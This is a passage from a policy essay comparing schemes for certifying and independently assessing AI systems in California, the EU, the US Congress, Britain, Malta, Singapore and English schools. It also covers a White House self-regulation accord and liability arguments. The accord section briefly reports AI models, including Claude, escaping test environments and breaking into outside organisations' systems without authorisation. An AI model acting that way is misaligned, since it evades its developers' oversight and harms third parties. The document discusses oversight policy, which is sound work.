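The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

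Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. The recommendations would add the two parts of a regulatory market that SB 813 lacks, because the state would decide what AI companies must achieve and the companies would have to submit to assessment. The emergency powers go further than a regulatory market needs. They resemble the powers to block models in the federal bills, and they suggest that the state does not expect private assessors to catch everything.

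California would need new legislation for most of this plan. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly. Andrew Freedman of Fathom called the plan "a detailed roadmap" for putting independent oversight into practice (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). In December a bill called the Assure Act took up part of the plan. It would place outside auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). If such a law passes, the criteria that the agency is now writing for a voluntary scheme could determine who may inspect frontier developers.

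### How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also uses private assessors, but only for some of the systems it classes as high-risk. All high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. How a maker shows that a system meets them depends on the type of system.

An algebra tutoring program that grades pupils and uses the grades to steer their lessons would probably count as high-risk, because education is one of the areas the Act lists. Without outside help, the maker would check its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. Systems for hiring, credit scoring and most other listed uses follow the same route.

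Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, are subject to stricter rules. The maker can choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the specifications that the European Commission may issue in their place. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an assessor that a national authority has designated and reported to the Commission. Notified bodies are usually private firms. If the police, immigration authorities or an EU institution will use the system, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

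When AI is part of a product that already needs outside assessment, as many medical devices do, the Act adds its requirements to the existing procedure. The notified body that examines the device also examines the AI, so the maker does not need a second certificate.

When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it reviews the maker's quality management and technical documentation. It can see the training and test data, and it can run its own tests if the maker's are inadequate. It can demand access to the trained model only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. Its certificate lasts up to four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the maker planned and documented at the start. This exemption would have helped the algebra tutor's maker with small adjustments, but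 hardly with replacing the tutor's whole underlying model.

Harmonised standards supply the detail needed to test systems against the Act's general requirements. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no figure. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to work out the technical detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Makers may prove compliance in another way, but they must then make the argument themselves.

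The committees that write these standards have considerable power because they help decide how strict the Act is in practice. For biometric systems, they also affect who does the checking, since a maker without a suitable standard has to use a notified body. Without a standard, the tutor's maker would still assess its own product, but with less guidance on what counts as good enough. The standards ran late, which was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

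None of these routes applies to frontier models themselves. The Act places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, whom the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. Private assessors in Europe therefore mostly check particular products, whereas California's advisers want them to work inside the companies that build the most powerful models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, relies more on private assessors than any other bill in Congress. Private firms would do much of the verification, but the revised version would give them no binding federal safety standards to apply.

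The missing standards matter because assessors need something to assess against. Under the AI Act the legislature sets the requirements, and under Hadfield and Clark's scheme the government sets the target. Without either, assessors may have to rely on a developer's own published commitments, and a company could get a good assessment by promising little. The bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so California could fill part of the gap by adopting the baseline standards in its roadmap.

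### Why Britain would start with the profession

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, the British term for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and reporting the results. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised concerns about the quality of these firms' work. A company that cannot judge an AI system may also be unable to judge the firm it hires to examine one, so the market for assessors can have the same problem as Akerlof's market for used cars.

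The department considered three ways of raising quality: supporting certification or registration of the individual professionals who do the work, certification of the processes they use, or accreditation of the firms that employ them. It preferred to start with the professionals, because certifying a process or accrediting a firm requires some agreement on how to assess an AI system properly, and the technical standards for that were still immature. A profession can define the skills and ethics it expects of its members sooner, and can revise them as methods change. Singapore has chosen accreditation for its AI testers.

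The department planned to start with a consortium of interested organisations, which would draft a voluntary code of ethics, then a skills framework and guidance on the information assessors need from their clients. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, but did not propose requiring anyone to buy an assessment.

Cihon and colleagues gave low marks to certificates for individuals, which may seem to count against the British choice, but those marks reflected schemes such as Finland's public course on AI. A demanding professional qualification could do better. The greater difficulty is access to the system, without which even a well-qualified assessor can do little. The planned guidance could help an assessor negotiate access with a client, but it would not oblige the client to grant it.

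### The four schemes compared

| Scheme | Who sets the criteria | Who checks the assessor | What a pass brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The Government Operations Agency sets the criteria for IVOs. Each IVO proposes its own methods for assessing AI. | The same agency, which can end a designation or strike an auditor off the register | Evidence that a court may consider, but no certificate and no state endorsement |
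| EU AI Act | EU legislators set the requirements, and European standards bodies supply the detail. | A national authority designates and monitors notified bodies. Makers that assess themselves have no outside assessor. | The CE mark and access to the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal safety standards | Presumably the new regulator in the Commerce Department | No guarantee of release, since the government could still block a dangerous model |
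| UK roadmap | A consortium drafts the code of ethics and the skills framework for assessors. | A future professional certification scheme | A credential for the assessor, with no legal effect for the AI system |

The EU is the only one of the four where a company must pass an assessment to sell its product, but its notified bodies work to common requirements and compete mainly on price and speed. California's IVOs can compete on methods, as Hadfield and Clark wanted. But as long as the state sets no required result, two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without breaking any rule, and the developer could hire the more lenient one.

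## The case for starting with a voluntary pilot

To hold every assessor to the same result, a government must know which result to require and how to measure it. Supporters of a staged pilot doubt that governments know this yet for most AI systems. They would start with a small, voluntary scheme and set in advance the points at which the government would decide whether to expand it, make it binding or drop it.

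A few dozen voluntary assessments can show a ministry which criteria assessors can test and which are too vague to use. They can also show what an assessment costs, whether small makers can afford one, and which companies volunteer. If the ministry learns this only after a law has passed, makers will already have suffered from its mistakes, and the legislature will have to correct them.

### When it pays to learn first

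Waiting also has drawbacks, and a rough calculation with invented numbers shows when it is still worthwhile. Suppose a ministry is considering a compulsory safety test for AI tutors. The rule would bring a net benefit of £30 million a year if the test is good, but if the test is poor, it would cost £20 million a year in fees and lost products without making any child safer. The ministry thinks the test is good with probability *p*.

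If *p* is the probability that the test is good, making it compulsory at once is worth 10 × (30*p* − 20(1 − *p*)), or 500*p* − 200, in millions of pounds over ten years. A two-year pilot would cost £3 million and show whether the test is good. The ministry would then make the test compulsory for the remaining eight years only if it is good, so this option is worth 8 × 30*p* − 3, or 240*p* − 3. The pilot is the better choice whenever *p* is below about 0.76. At even odds, the pilot is worth £117 million, compared with £50 million for the immediate rule.

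This assumes the ministry is stuck with a bad rule for the full ten years. If it could recognise a poor test after two years and repeal the rule, acting at once would be worth 340*p* − 40, or £130 million at even odds, and the pilot would be better only if *p* were below 0.37. The case for a pilot therefore depends on both how hard the law is to repeal and how little the government knows. Certification laws are probably harder to repeal than most, because assessors build businesses on them and makers that have paid for a certificate want their rivals to have to pay too.

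### Malta opened a scheme and waited for applicants

On 3 October 2019 Silvio Schembri, a junior minister in Malta, launched what he called the world's first national AI certification programme. It was part of a strategy to make the country an "Ultimate AI Launchpad", according to the Government of Malta's *Launch of Malta’s National AI Strategy and the first-world AI Certification programme* (2019). Schembri said a certificate would give applicants "valuable recognition in the marketplace" for developing AI ethically, transparently and responsibly.

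The programme extended a legal framework under which the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) already certified "innovative technology arrangements", until then mainly blockchain systems. It was still out for consultation on the day of the launch. It opened in 2020, and Cihon and colleagues found that it had received no applications by the time of their survey.

Some interest seems to have followed. In *Malta at the forefront of technology certification*, Kenneth Brincat, the authority's new chief executive, told Camilleri Clarke that more and more businesses were asking for certification. He was speaking of all the authority's certificates and gave no figures. He also said that Malta was short of people with blockchain and AI skills, and that the authority could not issue fines because certification was voluntary. He expected EU rules to change that.

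The authority later reviewed the scheme and put a new, risk-based framework out for consultation. In the OECD's database of AI policies, *AI Certification Programme* (2025) lists the original scheme as non-binding and "Inactive – initiative complete". The newer framework has graded assessment levels and a sandbox, a supervised process for assessing projects while they are still in development.

How many AI certificates Malta has issued remains unclear. One recent award is on the public record, MDIA's *Mark of Credit* (2026), which went to the country's environment ministry for its Smart Utilities AI Pilot Project. It attests that the project satisfactorily completed the sandbox at Assessment Level 1 for four control objectives:

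- data privacy and security;
- change management;
- organisational structures;
- alignment with Malta's ethical AI framework.

The mark is not a licence or an approval to operate. The authority decided, at its own discretion, that any problems were minor or non-critical. The document does not list them or give an error rate or any other measure of how well the system works. The mark is valid for the calendar year 2026, although the authority's letter is dated 16 April of that year. The ministry must keep a visible link to the mark on its website throughout the year.

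A buyer could learn from this that someone had looked at how the ministry handles data and manages changes. The award is poor evidence of demand, because one part of government gave it to another. The 2019 strategy planned six public AI projects, including one in utilities, so the ministry's project may well come from the same plan.

Malta did end up with an experienced regulator. In MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025, its chairperson says the authority grew from certifying technology to a broader role in AI, cybersecurity and data governance. It had 44 employees, 37.5 per cent more than in 2024, and had become the lead national authority for the EU's AI Act. The early certification work may have helped, though EU law would have required Malta to have such an authority anyway. The programme was still discouraging as a test of whether companies want a voluntary AI certificate.

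### Singapore tested products before it accredited anyone

Singapore started with testing and left certification for later. In February 2025, its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to the digital ministry (MDDI)'s *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), the pilot was meant to shape future testing standards and help the market for testing services grow.

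The pilot paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Some organisations found their own partners, and the AI Verify Foundation matched the rest. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. Almost all the applications were already in production, and most still involved people in their decisions (AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*). The participants came from ten industries, and the organisers published the findings and 17 case studies on 29 May 2025, less than four months after launch (AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*).

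Most work on AI testing had looked at the safety of the underlying models, whereas these firms examined whole applications, including the data sources and other software connected to the model. Each connection is another place where something can fail. The acceptable error rate also depends on the use. A hospital, for example, can tolerate fewer mistakes than a customer service desk. AI Verify Foundation's findings favour certifying a finished product for a named use over certifying the model inside it.

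The organisers also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results (EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*). If so, an assessment takes a good deal of skilled labour, and a government that made assessments compulsory would soon need many more experts than Singapore's 16 firms employ. The finding is from May 2025, and current AI models can probably do some of that work.

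IMDA turned the results into a voluntary "starter kit" for companies. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks the kit covered at first: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to deliberate attack. The list is shorter than the ISO/IEC draft's 25 properties, but testers could draw on recent experience of working on real products.

On 7 July 2025 the pilot became a continuing programme, which OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes. By May 2026 it had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors, including AI agents, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot's 17, because GovInsider counts from February 2025. If so, the programme tested only about 13 more applications in the following year, which suggests that volunteers are easier to find for a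 launch than for a routine service.

On 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, announced that the AI Verify Foundation would accredit AI testing firms from the third quarter of the year. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026) explained that businesses had trouble identifying capable testers because there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. Under the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, an accredited firm has the technical skill and operational readiness to evaluate AI systems within a defined scope. The accreditation applies only to the firm, so an application it has tested may still have done badly in the tests.

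Singapore's trial attracted 17 deployers in under four months, while Malta's programme at first attracted none. The comparison favours Singapore because its trial had no pass mark, so companies could not fail. But a trial without a pass mark may be the best way to get companies to give assessors access while the tests are still crude.

The Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certification bodies, ran a pilot with the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that has developed its own AI certification scheme. When the accreditor is involved from the start, a trial can be used to test the criteria and the assessors together.

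### England's plan for school software

England is planning a scheme that would cover products much like the algebra tutor. The scheme can build on criteria the Department for Education (DfE) has already published. DfE's *Generative AI* (2025) set out safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges, and a January 2026 update added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

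Some of these standards would be easy to turn into tests. Under the current version of DfE's *Generative AI*, a tutor should begin with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. An assessor could run 1,000 conversations and count how often the tutor shows the solution too early. The tutor should also alert staff when a pupil says something that suggests a safeguarding problem, and an assessor could test this in the same way. However, the standards give no pass rates, so two assessors could count the same failures and disagree on whether the tutor passes.

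Other standards are much harder to test. Suppliers should make "every effort" to mitigate long-term developmental harm to learners, but an assessor would have to follow pupils for years to know whether a product had caused any. For certification, the assessor could check only for precautions, such as a published plan for monitoring children's development.

So far suppliers have judged themselves. Nine days after the January 2026 update, Teachmate (2026), a company that sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table of how it met each standard. The company said its users included more than 380,000 educators and 2,300 schools. Its chief executive and technology chief had helped the department develop the standards. Suppliers know better than officials what a product can do, so their advice is useful in drafting the standards, but it gives them some influence over the standards they will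 later have to meet.

The EDDS Institute told Parliament in written evidence that existing certification schemes and procurement rules for educational technology rely heavily on suppliers' own documents and policy statements, with little independent checking of how a system behaves.

A separate government-funded pilot checked whether educational products help pupils as much as their makers say. It found the evidence fragmented and most of the claims "impossible to substantiate", according to *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026). The pilot dealt with educational benefit, not safety. Still, if the department had passed a law requiring proof of benefit, most of these suppliers would presumably have been in breach on the first day. The pilot exposed the lack of evidence without putting them in that position.

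On 3 November 2026 the education minister Paul Waugh said that schools wanted to be certain that the products they buy are safe (Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026)). A week later the Department for Education opened a consultation on a certification scheme. The plan covers four categories of product, and press reports mention management information systems, which hold pupils' records, filtering tools, AI tutoring tools and platforms for pupils with special educational needs and disabilities. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to design products to minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children.

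According to *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026), the scheme would be voluntary at first, but ministers may make it a legal requirement if uptake is low. The department would run the scheme, accredited assessors would examine the products, and suppliers would pay fees. The department expects to need at least 18 months to build the scheme. The proposal followed a report by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which had found recurring compliance gaps.

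The threat of a law gives suppliers an incentive to join that was missing from Malta's scheme. But low uptake is an ambiguous trigger for legislation. Suppliers may stay away because their products would fail, which is a good reason to compel them to join. They may also stay away because the fee is too high for a small company or because the test is poor, in which case a law would make matters worse. The department will need to find out why, for instance by testing some products whose makers have not applied.

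The pilot will also need assessors. In 2025, UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, had seven certification bodies close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and 12 more working through their applications. These bodies would be qualified to audit a company's procedures, but running a thousand test conversations while posing as an unhappy twelve-year-old takes a different skill. Some of the 18 months will probably be spent training assessors in it.

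### A staged design in five steps

These programmes suggest a sequence in which a government takes each step only when it has evidence to support it. The table applies this sequence to AI tutors in schools. Its thresholds are illustrative. No government has adopted them, and a real scheme would adjust them to the product and the harm.

| Step | What the ministry does | Evidence that should permit the next step | Illustrative threshold |
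|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft criteria | Writes requirements with advice from suppliers, teachers, child-safety experts and assessors | Different assessors apply the criteria in the same way | Three assessors separately judge 100 conversations and agree on at least 90 |
| 2. Trial assessments | Pays for tests of volunteers' products, with no pass or fail | The tests find real faults at a bearable cost | Assessors catch all of 14 deliberately faulty versions, and the median assessment costs under £20,000 |
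| 3. Voluntary mark | Lets accredited assessors certify products, and publishes a list | The mark separates better products from worse ones, and schools have a choice | Marked tutors fail repeat tests at most half as often as 30 unmarked ones chosen at random, and every main subject has at least five marked tutors |
| 4. Purchasing rule | Requires state schools to buy only certified tutors | Certificates stay reliable under commercial pressure, and harm continues outside the rule | Secret rechecks overturn at most one certificate in 20, and at least a fifth of pupils who use AI tutors still use uncertified ones |
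| 5. Legal duty | Requires a certificate for every tutor sold for children's use | The duty does enough good to keep | Serious incidents per 100,000 pupils fall by a quarter within three years, or the duty lapses |

England has arguably done most of the drafting in step 1, but the agreement test would still be worth running. About half of the 100 conversations should contain a clear breach of the criteria, because otherwise assessors who pass everything would agree nearly every time.

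Step 2 uses 14 faulty versions because, in the earlier example of the market for tutors, the certificate stopped working once more than one unsafe tutor in five passed. An assessor who passed one in five would have a 0.8^14, or about 4 per cent, chance of catching all 14. A perfect score therefore gives the ministry roughly 95 per cent confidence that the assessor passes fewer than one in five. This holds only if the planted faults resemble those in real products, and the ministry should keep the faults secret so that assessors cannot prepare for them.

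A ministry can also use step 2 to learn what assessments cost. In Singapore, pairing deployers with testers produced 17 case studies. A ministry that collected invoices along with such reports could compare the cost of assessing simple and complicated products, then decide whether small suppliers need a lower fee.

Volunteers are a biased sample, which matters most at step 3. Suppose 200 tutors are on sale, 40 makers apply for the mark, and 36 pass. From that 90 per cent pass rate, the ministry might expect a purchasing rule to exclude only 20 tutors. But if careful makers applied first and only half of the other 160 tutors would pass, the rule would exclude 84, and some schools would lose a tutor in the middle of the year. The ministry can avoid this surprise by buying ordinary subscriptions to a random sample of unmarked tutors and having assessors test them.

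The ministry can use the same sample to check whether marked tutors are better than unmarked ones, which is enough for a school choosing between them. A difference would not prove that certification had made any tutor safer, because the makers who sought the mark may already have been more careful. To estimate the scheme's effect, the ministry could compare each product's score at its first assessment with its score after the maker has fixed the faults.

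For suppliers that sell only to state schools, a purchasing rule works like a licence, so the evidence for step 4 should be nearly as strong as for a law. But a ministry can usually change its own purchasing rules faster than it can amend legislation, so by the earlier calculation a mistake would do much less harm.

A legal duty would help only if children are still at risk from products that the purchasing rule doesn't cover, such as AI tutors that parents buy for use at home. If almost all pupils have already switched to certified tutors, the law would mostly add paperwork, so the threshold for step 5 includes the share of pupils who still use uncertified ones.

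Every step also needs a deadline. A ministry might allow 18 months to meet each threshold and, if it is missed, either rewrite the criteria and repeat the step once or close the scheme. Without a deadline, suppliers that want to avoid regulation could keep asking for another trial, and officials might keep offering an unused certificate for years because closing the scheme would look like failure. Publishing the thresholds at the start makes both harder.

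### Products will be in use before the certificate exists

The obvious objection is that this design takes too long. The British government wants AI tutoring tools to be available to schools by the end of 2027 and thinks up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit (*450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*). Even if the DfE had started building its certification scheme on the day the consultation opened, a scheme that took 18 months to build would not be ready until May 2028, when the tools would have been in classrooms for at least four months. If the first four steps of the design took 6, 12, 24 and 18 months, the legal duty would take effect after five years, by which time the products in the original trial would probably be obsolete.

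The objection is correct about the first generation of products, and a pilot cannot protect the children who use them. Other measures can give those children some protection. British data protection law and the Online Safety Act already apply to many of these products. The government is also helping to create the new tutoring tools, so even without a certificate it can write the draft criteria into its contracts and require test results before any pupil uses the tools. For other products, the department could ask suppliers to publish a self-declaration like Teachmate's, with the underlying test results, and to report serious incidents. Those reports would also provide the baseline needed to tell whether a later legal duty has reduced harm.

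The harm from delay depends on the product. Suppose uncertified tutors cause five serious incidents a year per 100,000 pupils and certified ones cause one. For 450,000 pupils, each year without certification would then mean 18 more incidents. That is a good reason to move quickly through the early steps, but a school can stop using a faulty tutor the same day, and a rushed test might not have prevented the incidents.

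Moving this slowly is much harder to defend for frontier models, because a developer could publish a dangerous model's weights while the pilot is still at step 2. A government could reasonably run a staged pilot for school software and similar products while giving an agency the power to block the few models whose release might do irreversible harm. The government would then have to decide which rules apply when a school product runs on one of those models.

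## The case against a government certificate

Opponents reject the premise of even a carefully staged pilot, that a government certificate is worth having once the tests are good enough. Some think that companies' own controls, existing law and the courts will do more for safety than a certifying agency could. Others want outsiders to examine AI systems but fear that a certificate issued too early would mislead the public and protect the companies that hold it.

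### Company controls, existing law and the courts

A developer knows its models better than any agency will, and it can change a safeguard on the day it finds a fault. It may still lack a reason to spend enough on safety. Courts can provide one by making it pay for the harm it causes, and no official has to write a criterion or even know that a particular safeguard exists. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A company that has to pay for the accident saves $4 million in expected damages, so it installs the safeguard. If the safeguard cost $6 million, the company would leave it out, and society would be no worse off, because the safeguard would cost more than the expected harm it prevented.

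On this view, a certifying agency would direct effort towards whatever its criteria happen to list, and it would duplicate existing law. For example, a lender that discriminates by race breaks the same American law whether a clerk or a model made the decision, and the regulators who enforce that law understand lending better than an AI agency would.

At a hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the United States owes much of its later economic lead over Europe to its lighter regulation of the early internet under President Clinton. He asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be disastrous. That September Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules if they explained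 how they would manage the risks.

The comparison with Europe is weak evidence about certification, because the two economies also differ in energy costs, capital markets and much else. Cruz also does not seem to oppose every federal power over AI models. By September 2026 he was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar on the bill that would let the government block certain models.

### The White House accord

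The fullest attempt to put self-regulation into practice is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Opponents blocked the Warner bill in the Senate on the same day. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Senior executives of six companies signed the accord alongside Trump: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI).

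The text fills about a page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through its clauses. It opens with the principle that the safety of a technology is up to the company that develops it, which should also earn the trust of its customers and the public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models must have robust processes for resolving problems promptly, and each must set up four layers of "controls and audits":

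1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
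3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. In a closing clause, they acknowledged that it may "over time" make sense to turn these steps into law, but committed to them whether or not that happens.

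Incidents at AI companies clearly prompted the reference to hacking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

The accord appears to contain no penalty for a company that breaks it, and it names nobody to decide whether one has. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

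The design is reasonable for self-regulation. Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives should find it harder to ignore a team that also reports to independent directors. The accord also covers training, so it should apply to tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

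### An outside check without a public enforcer

The third layer is the weak point, because the outside auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. If a developer plans to monitor a tenth of what its agents do, and does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same weakness.

The company also chooses the auditor, and the auditor's report goes to the company's own board. If the board does nothing, no public body has to be told. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. The accord leaves this open because it doesn't require auditors to be accredited. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such a requirement. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators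 will produce meaningful oversight.

Existing law might provide some of the missing enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company could face such a case if it publicly promised an outside audit and never commissioned one. Proving that its controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because the word has no agreed meaning. Neither case would apply to developers that did not sign, because they made no such promises.

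Courts are limited in a different way, because they act after the harm. This is good enough for many products, since the prospect of paying damages changes what companies do beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that this deterrent breaks down when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might do, or when it may escape a lawsuit altogether.

If the accident in the earlier example would instead cost $100 billion, a $1 billion safeguard that again cut its chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would prevent $4 billion of expected harm, so it would be well worth having. But a company with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would be worth only $800 million to its shareholders, and they would rather go without it.

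The largest developers have more than that to lose. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. But much of that value depends on future profits and might vanish in the same disaster that produced the claims. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no court could compensate anyone for harm on that scale.

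AI developers may escape lawsuits more easily than kettle makers. A victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker. American computer-crime law also generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to apply when an agent breaks into a system against its developer's wishes. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act evidently saw a gap here, because their draft would make developers liable for unintended actions.

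Insurance could in principle fix part of this, since insurers that expect to pay large claims will charge careless companies more. But they must be able to tell which companies are careless. A Fortune article (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification would give them one. If so, relying on insurance instead of certification would still require much the same assessments.

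None of this shows that an agency would judge an AI algebra tutor better than the courts would. The harms from such a product are mostly limited, and a school can sue or cancel its contract, so the first objection is strongest there. But a few models could do more damage than their makers could pay for, and relying on the courts for those leaves too much to chance.

### A certificate issued too early

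The other objection comes largely from people who want more outside scrutiny. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, supports outside assessment but thinks governments can easily get it wrong. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, says a badly built system could overlook the most consequential ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

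All three failures could occur in certifying the algebra tutor. An assessor might test its answers about self-harm thoroughly but never examine the software that passes the alert to a teacher. The assessor might also check whether the tutor gives instructions for making weapons, which few twelve-year-olds will request, and miss that it humiliates slow learners. The maker might then show a court the certificate as proof that it had taken care.

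Whether a weak certificate misleads people enough to hurt them depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose that 100 AI tutors are for sale and 20 are unsafe. The certificate goes to every safe tutor and half of the unsafe ones. Schools can also run their own trial, which never rejects a safe tutor. The table shows the share of unsafe tutors among those a school might then buy, assuming the certificate and the trial miss faults independently.

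| What schools rely on | If their own trial catches 70% of unsafe tutors | If it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Their own trial only | 7% | 17% |
| The certificate only | 11% | 11% |
| Both | 4% | 9% |

A school is worse off if it stops running good trials of AI products because the products have a certificate. The certificate still helps schools that could never judge the products well, even if they trust it blindly. A certificate is therefore premature if it is weaker than the checks it replaces. A ministry could find out whether it is by asking schools what they check now and whether they would stop if products were certified.

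Shielding certified companies from liability is a separate problem, which more careful buyers would not solve. Suppose a maker knows of a fault that would cost £2 million to fix and would otherwise lead to £3 million in expected damages. It would fix the fault. If a statute halved damages for certificate holders, the repair would save only £1.5 million in expected damages, so the maker would leave the fault in place if the product could still pass its assessment. Liability protection is therefore most harmful, and least justified, when the assessment is poor.

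The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) raised a version of this worry about an earlier White House plan for testing frontier models in secret. It asked whether anyone could hold a company liable for the damage if the company made a false claim about safety and still got the government's approval. Cato concluded that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none.

Letting developers pick their own assessors could worsen both problems. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on New York's law for frontier developers, argues that this practice reproduces the biases behind serious failures in other industries, even where the law has rules on conflicts of interest. A government seal on such an assessment would make it look more independent than it is.

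### Why waiting also has a cost

These are good arguments against a bad certificate, but they do not settle when a certificate is good enough. While governments wait for a better test, schools and hospitals keep buying AI products based on the makers' own safety claims, and many of them are in the right-hand column of the table. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, from September 2026, says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund assessors, which could begin work before anyone issued a certificate.

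A government can also limit how much safety a certificate implies. In an earlier report on auditing, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommended that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. It also recommended matching an assessment's independence and specificity to the assessment's goals, and warned that narrow assessments, though often better at prompting action, should not crowd out broader inquiry. An AI tutor's certificate could follow this advice by listing both the tests the tutor passed and the risks that nobody tested. A label such as "Passed 1,000 conversations on self-harm, version 4.2; effects on learning not assessed" would be less attractive than "safe for schools" but more accurate.

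A government can also add liability protection later, since a certificate doesn't require it. California dropped it before passing SB 813. But companies have less reason to apply for a certificate with fewer legal benefits, as Malta found. A government that starts with crude tests may therefore do better to offer companies money or purchasing preferences than protection from lawsuits.

### Five questions behind the disagreement

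People who hold the four views differ in how much they trust governments and companies, and evidence may not change that. But much of the disagreement concerns matters of fact:

1. **Testing.** Can an assessor distinguish a safe AI system from an unsafe one well enough to support a certificate, and for how long does the result hold? If not, a state licence has no better basis than a voluntary mark, and the fear of misleading certificates is justified.
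2. **Assessors.** Do assessors stay competent and honest when the companies they examine pay them? Private assessment depends on this, and so does the accord's third layer. A public agency avoids the client's money but has to find the staff.
3. **Uptake.** Do voluntary schemes spread beyond the companies that were already careful, and do governments make them binding when they should? A staged pilot that never leaves its first stage is little different from having no certificate.
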